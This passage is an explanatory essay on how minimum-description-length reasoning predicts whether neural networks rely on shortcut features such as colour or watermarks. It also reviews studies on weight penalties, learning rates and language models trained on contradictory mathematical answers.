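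$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. High digits are usually red and low ones usually green, so colour gives the right answer for 75% of the images, while shape gives it for all of them. Let the colour rule take 20 bits and the shape rule 2,000. Each label then takes 0.81 bits to encode with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. The learner can also ignore the images and list the labels at one bit each. The totals in bits are:

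| Examples | List of labels | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 61 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 831 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,133 | 2,000 |

The colour rule becomes the shortest option at 106 examples, and the shape rule becomes the shortest at about 2,440. Between those two points, a perfect MDL learner relies on colour and fails if the colours change. The number of examples it needs before switching to shape depends on how often the colour rule fails in training. If colour were right 99% of the time, the learner would switch at about 24,500 examples, and if colour were always right, it would never switch.

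More data can also make a learner less reliable if the unreliable feature is the complex one. Suppose that 15% of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts only 85% of them and each label takes 0.61 bits to encode. Colour alone now predicts nothing. But each image also carries one of 100 watermarks showing where it came from, and the watermark and colour together give the recorded label exactly, even when that label is wrong. This rule takes 10,000 bits because the learner has to memorise the watermarks. The shape rule becomes the shortest option at about 5,100 examples, and the watermark rule overtakes it at about 13,100. The learner therefore uses shape if it has 10,000 examples, but with 20,000 it uses the watermarks and fails on images from a new source.

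### Testing the crossover on coloured digits

The researchers built both situations from 280,000 handwritten digits. In the first, colour gave the right label for 75% of the images. In the second, they flipped 15% of the labels and reversed the meaning of the colours in half of the images. Its watermark was a column of 32 pixels, with 50 patterns for each half of the images.

They estimated a feature's description length by shuffling all the other features, so that a network could learn only that one, and measuring the prequential regret. They then trained new networks normally on datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell.

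The networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes. In the first situation, they relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate sizes and shifted to the watermarks at larger ones. The researchers also varied how well each feature predicted the label and how many watermarks there were. Across these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, because a network can rely partly on each feature.

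Some of this agreement follows from the method. The regret measures how quickly a network learns each feature separately, and the switching point also depends on that speed. A code unrelated to training, such as the linguists' count of digits and connections, would have been a stricter test. The result is still informative because measurements on separate features correctly predicted which feature would win when they competed. The networks had very little weight decay, so the benchmark supports the view that ordinary training already behaves as if it counted the bits needed to describe the model.

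### What an explicit charge would change

Suppose the training objective is $\beta L + N\ell$, where $L$ is the model's length in bits, $N$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ is the average loss per example, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on length. Minimising this gives the same answer as minimising $L + (N/\beta)\,\ell$, so for an ideal learner, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as discarding half of the data. If ordinary training already acts like a penalty with $\beta = 1$, adding an explicit penalty of the same size would raise $\beta$ to 2.

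In the first example, this would do harm, because the learner would keep using colour until it had about 4,880 examples instead of 2,440. In the second, it would help by stopping the learner from using the watermarks until it had about 26,200 examples instead of 13,100, although the learner would also need twice as much data before it used shape. The researchers similarly note that limiting the amount of data can work as a form of regularisation.

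Whether a stronger penalty on complexity helps therefore depends on whether the reliable feature is simpler than the unreliable one. The training data can't show whether it is, because both features predict the labels there. In the standard shortcut benchmarks, the shortcut is the simpler feature, so a stronger penalty would tend to make the model rely on it for longer.

Changing how features are encoded may work better than changing how heavily description length is penalized. The researchers suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, because the network already contains much of what it needs to represent them. Shape would then be worth learning with fewer examples. But the same could be true of an unreliable feature that resembles something learned in pretraining.

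Transformers that learn in context also trade fit against complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained them on several kinds of task, including predicting draws from a fixed set of urns with different mixtures of balls. A network can memorise the training urns and identify which one the balls come from, or it can estimate any mixture from the balls drawn so far, much as Laplace's rule does for coins. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but fails on new ones, and requires more storage as the number of urns grows.

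With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorisation. A formula that weighs each method's loss against its complexity, with three fitted parameters, predicted their outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The delay before the switch grew faster than the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't add a heavier penalty on complexity, but doing so should preserve the general method for longer, because it is the simpler one here, as shape was in the watermark example.

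### A weight penalty that increases reliance on the shortcut

The closest evidence on adding a penalty comes from linear regression. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into a core part, which determines the answer, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core part. In a photograph of a boat, the boat is core and the blue background is spurious. They measure reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core part with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and checking whether the prediction still follows the original answer.

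Without a penalty, and with more examples than weights, the reliance averages zero. An L2 penalty creates some. A case with two weights and unlimited data shows why. Let the answer equal the core number exactly, and let the spurious number have a correlation of 0.5 with it:

| Penalty strength | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
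| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.47 |

Splitting one large weight into two smaller ones lowers the sum of squares, so the penalty makes the model rely partly on the spurious number. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights, which reduces that reliance again in absolute terms but makes the predictions useless.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples and core features that are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty strength that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where strengthening the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious part. Someone who tunes weight decay in the usual way, on held-out data from the training source, will therefore accept some of this reliance, because the spurious part also helps prediction on the held-out data.

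They also prove that a very wide network with a fixed random hidden layer makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an L2 penalty, which helps to explain why wide networks use shortcuts even when no penalty is added. The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function. In one experiment, it was about 0.05 with tanh, and the model relied on the spurious part. With a more nearly linear activation, it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost vanished. This fits a result from Teney and colleagues, who gave networks collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR photograph. ReLU networks relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two, but learned activation functions could shift this reliance towards either image.

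An L2 penalty doesn't measure description length, however. In the two-weight example, a penalty on the number of non-zero weights would favour the first row, which fits perfectly with a single weight, over all the others. The theorem therefore gives a reason to be wary of weight decay, but not of short descriptions. In real images, though, recognising the boat may take many weights and recognising the blue background only a few, so penalising the number of weights could still favour the background.

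### Networks that are both compressible and robust

Compressible networks can also be resistant to shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets with a known shortcut, such as digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and trained until the networks classified every training example correctly, mostly without an L1 or L2 penalty.

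Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate when the shortcut no longer worked. They also kept more of that accuracy after the researchers deleted 10% to 90% of their neurons. The pattern held for several architectures, including a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on photographs of faces. Large learning rates matched or outperformed L1 and L2 penalties, and sometimes combining them worked better still.

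Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to the exceptions, the few images whose colour doesn't match. Networks learn colour first, so they get these images wrong. Large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly, so its errors become confident, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. The exceptions then dominate the gradient and push the network away from relying on colour. With small steps, the network can keep the colour rule and memorise the exceptions.

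The solution that uses colour must also list the exceptions. With 1,500 exceptions among 60,000 digits, specifying which images are exceptions and what their labels are takes about 14,900 bits. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code took only 4,100 bits for all 60,000 MNIST labels, including the model. Under that code, the solution that uses shape has a much shorter total description, so the shorter solution is also the more reliable one. An explicit penalty on description length might help here if training could minimise it.

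The experiments don't show that compressing a network makes it robust, because the learning rate changed both compressibility and robustness at once. Description length also can't fully explain which feature a network uses. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that smaller batches, which make the training steps noisier, reduced reliance on colour in a two-class version of the digit task, even though batch size doesn't change the length of either rule.

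### Training on contradictory answers

Shortcuts are true patterns in the training data, but language models also train on false statements. One hope is that compression favours the truth, because correct statements follow from a few rules while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The first version of the paper claimed considerable support for the idea, but the November 2026 version withdraws most of that claim.

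There were two main kinds of error. Random errors replaced a step with a plausible wrong result, so a solution simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x might end with 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. Coherent errors applied one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a given type.

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. It is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are drawn at random from 17 possible wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 3%. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but half of the answers sampled from it would be wrong.

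Krestnikov's replacement counts all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

When half of the solutions in the data are wrong, a model compresses the data best by matching that frequency and giving the correct answer 50% of the time. This is true however many forms the errors take and however long the correct rule is. A model that gives the correct answer 59% of the time uses about 0.02 bits more per solution, if the two models treat wrong answers alike. Any preference for the truth must therefore come from the way training falls short of perfect compression.

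### Random errors and consistent ones

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of 59.0% against random errors. Pairwise accuracy was 87.4%, which overstates the advantage over chance by a factor of four. The share was 59.4% with a second set of training data, in which each problem appeared with only one solution. With two and four random errors per problem, the share fell to 44.9% and 36.1%, but the neutral values also fell, to 33.3% and 20%, so the preference for the correct answer did not shrink.

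Smaller models had shares of 18.6% to 44.1% on the main data, even though their pairwise accuracy was between 72% and 89%. A low share can also result from not having learned the arithmetic, which leaves a lot of probability on wrong answers, so these shares don't show a bias toward errors. On a related task, a model with 3.5 million parameters trained without any errors had a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million.

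When the errors followed one coherent false rule, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer in about 49% of comparisons. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which every mention of a name had the same false replacement. The models followed the majority even when it was wrong. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, a small model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair in these cases because each problem has only one wrong answer.

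Random errors did less damage than coherent ones to the models' written answers. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models generate solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5% right. A model that always picks the most probable next symbol can reach the correct answer only because random errors spread their probability among many alternatives. It can therefore be more reliable in use without assigning the correct answer any more probability.

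### Errors that follow a learnable pattern

Krestnikov next trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on errors that were neither random nor a single rule. For a multiplication problem, the false answer was the correct product plus a number from a table of ten, and the last digit of one of the factors determined which. If the digit 7 stood for an addition of 3, for example, 12 × 7 would become 87. The table gives the share of the correct answer for three ways of choosing the error:

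| Choice of the false answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The first and third rows use the same set of possible wrong answers. When two or three digits together determined the error, a harder pattern to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. When the choice of error depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share was again above 50%. The correct answer therefore loses its advantage when the errors follow a pattern that models can learn.

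It is less clear that the models preferred the false system. The 474-million-parameter model assigned roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the false answer that fits the pattern, and the remaining third to other wrong answers. A model that had fully learned the pattern would assign 50% each to the correct answer and the false one that fits the pattern, so this model seems to have learned it only partially. Krestnikov also warns that the models in the first and third rows trained on different problems, so those in the third row may simply have been less confident in the arithmetic.

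### The withdrawn claims

The most important claim for MDL was that the preference for the truth grows with the description length of the false system. Two experiments had seemed to support it. In one, Krestnikov assigned each problem one of several false rules at random. A two-part code then needs extra bits to specify which rule applies to each wrong solution, and those bits were supposed to favour the correct answers. Pairwise accuracy rose to 90.1% with ten rules, but the share of the correct answer fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

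In the other experiment, a false rule contained 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% with 1 constant to 71.8% with 64 when it was compared only with the error in the data. When it was compared with all possible errors, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The longer rules were harder to predict, so the models spread their probability over more wrong answers, which made the comparison with a single error look like a preference for the truth.

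Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models do worse than chance against coherent errors and that they prefer the truth at every size. The experiments did not measure compression, which remains an interpretation of the results. An error pattern that is easier to learn also takes less space to store, so the results on learnable errors fit either a preference for the more compressible system or a simple effect of predictability.

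One single-rule error doesn't fit the general finding. With one stored constant, the false rule was about as simple as the coherent rules, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at all four model sizes. It ranged from 55.6% at 86 million parameters to 63.0% at 12 million. Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule determines whether a model filters it out.

### What a charge could add

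None of these models had an explicit penalty on description length, so the experiments suggest limits to what compressing the data can achieve but don't test the effect of such a penalty. With 17 possible wrong answers, an ideal learner that ignores a coherent false rule needs about 4 extra bits to encode each false solution. If description length were penalized, it would therefore learn a 100-bit false rule only once the data contained about 25 false solutions.

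Leaving out the false rule wouldn't change the share of wrong answers, because half of the solutions would still be wrong. But the learner would spread that half over 17 answers, making the correct answer the most probable by far. A penalty on length could therefore make a model's top answers more reliable when a consistent error is rare. When the error is common, the false rule saves enough bits in the data to offset its own length as easily as a true rule of the same length would.

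Connections between statements may do more to separate truth from consistent falsehood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Tracking whether the text is true or false then helps the model predict what comes next, so ordinary prediction loss rewards it for doing so.

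In a related experiment, Krestnikov added steps that check a coherent false rule against other parts of mathematics. A false rule that clashes with those checks needs a longer description, because the model also has to encode the clashes. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million, but Krestnikov did not measure the share here.
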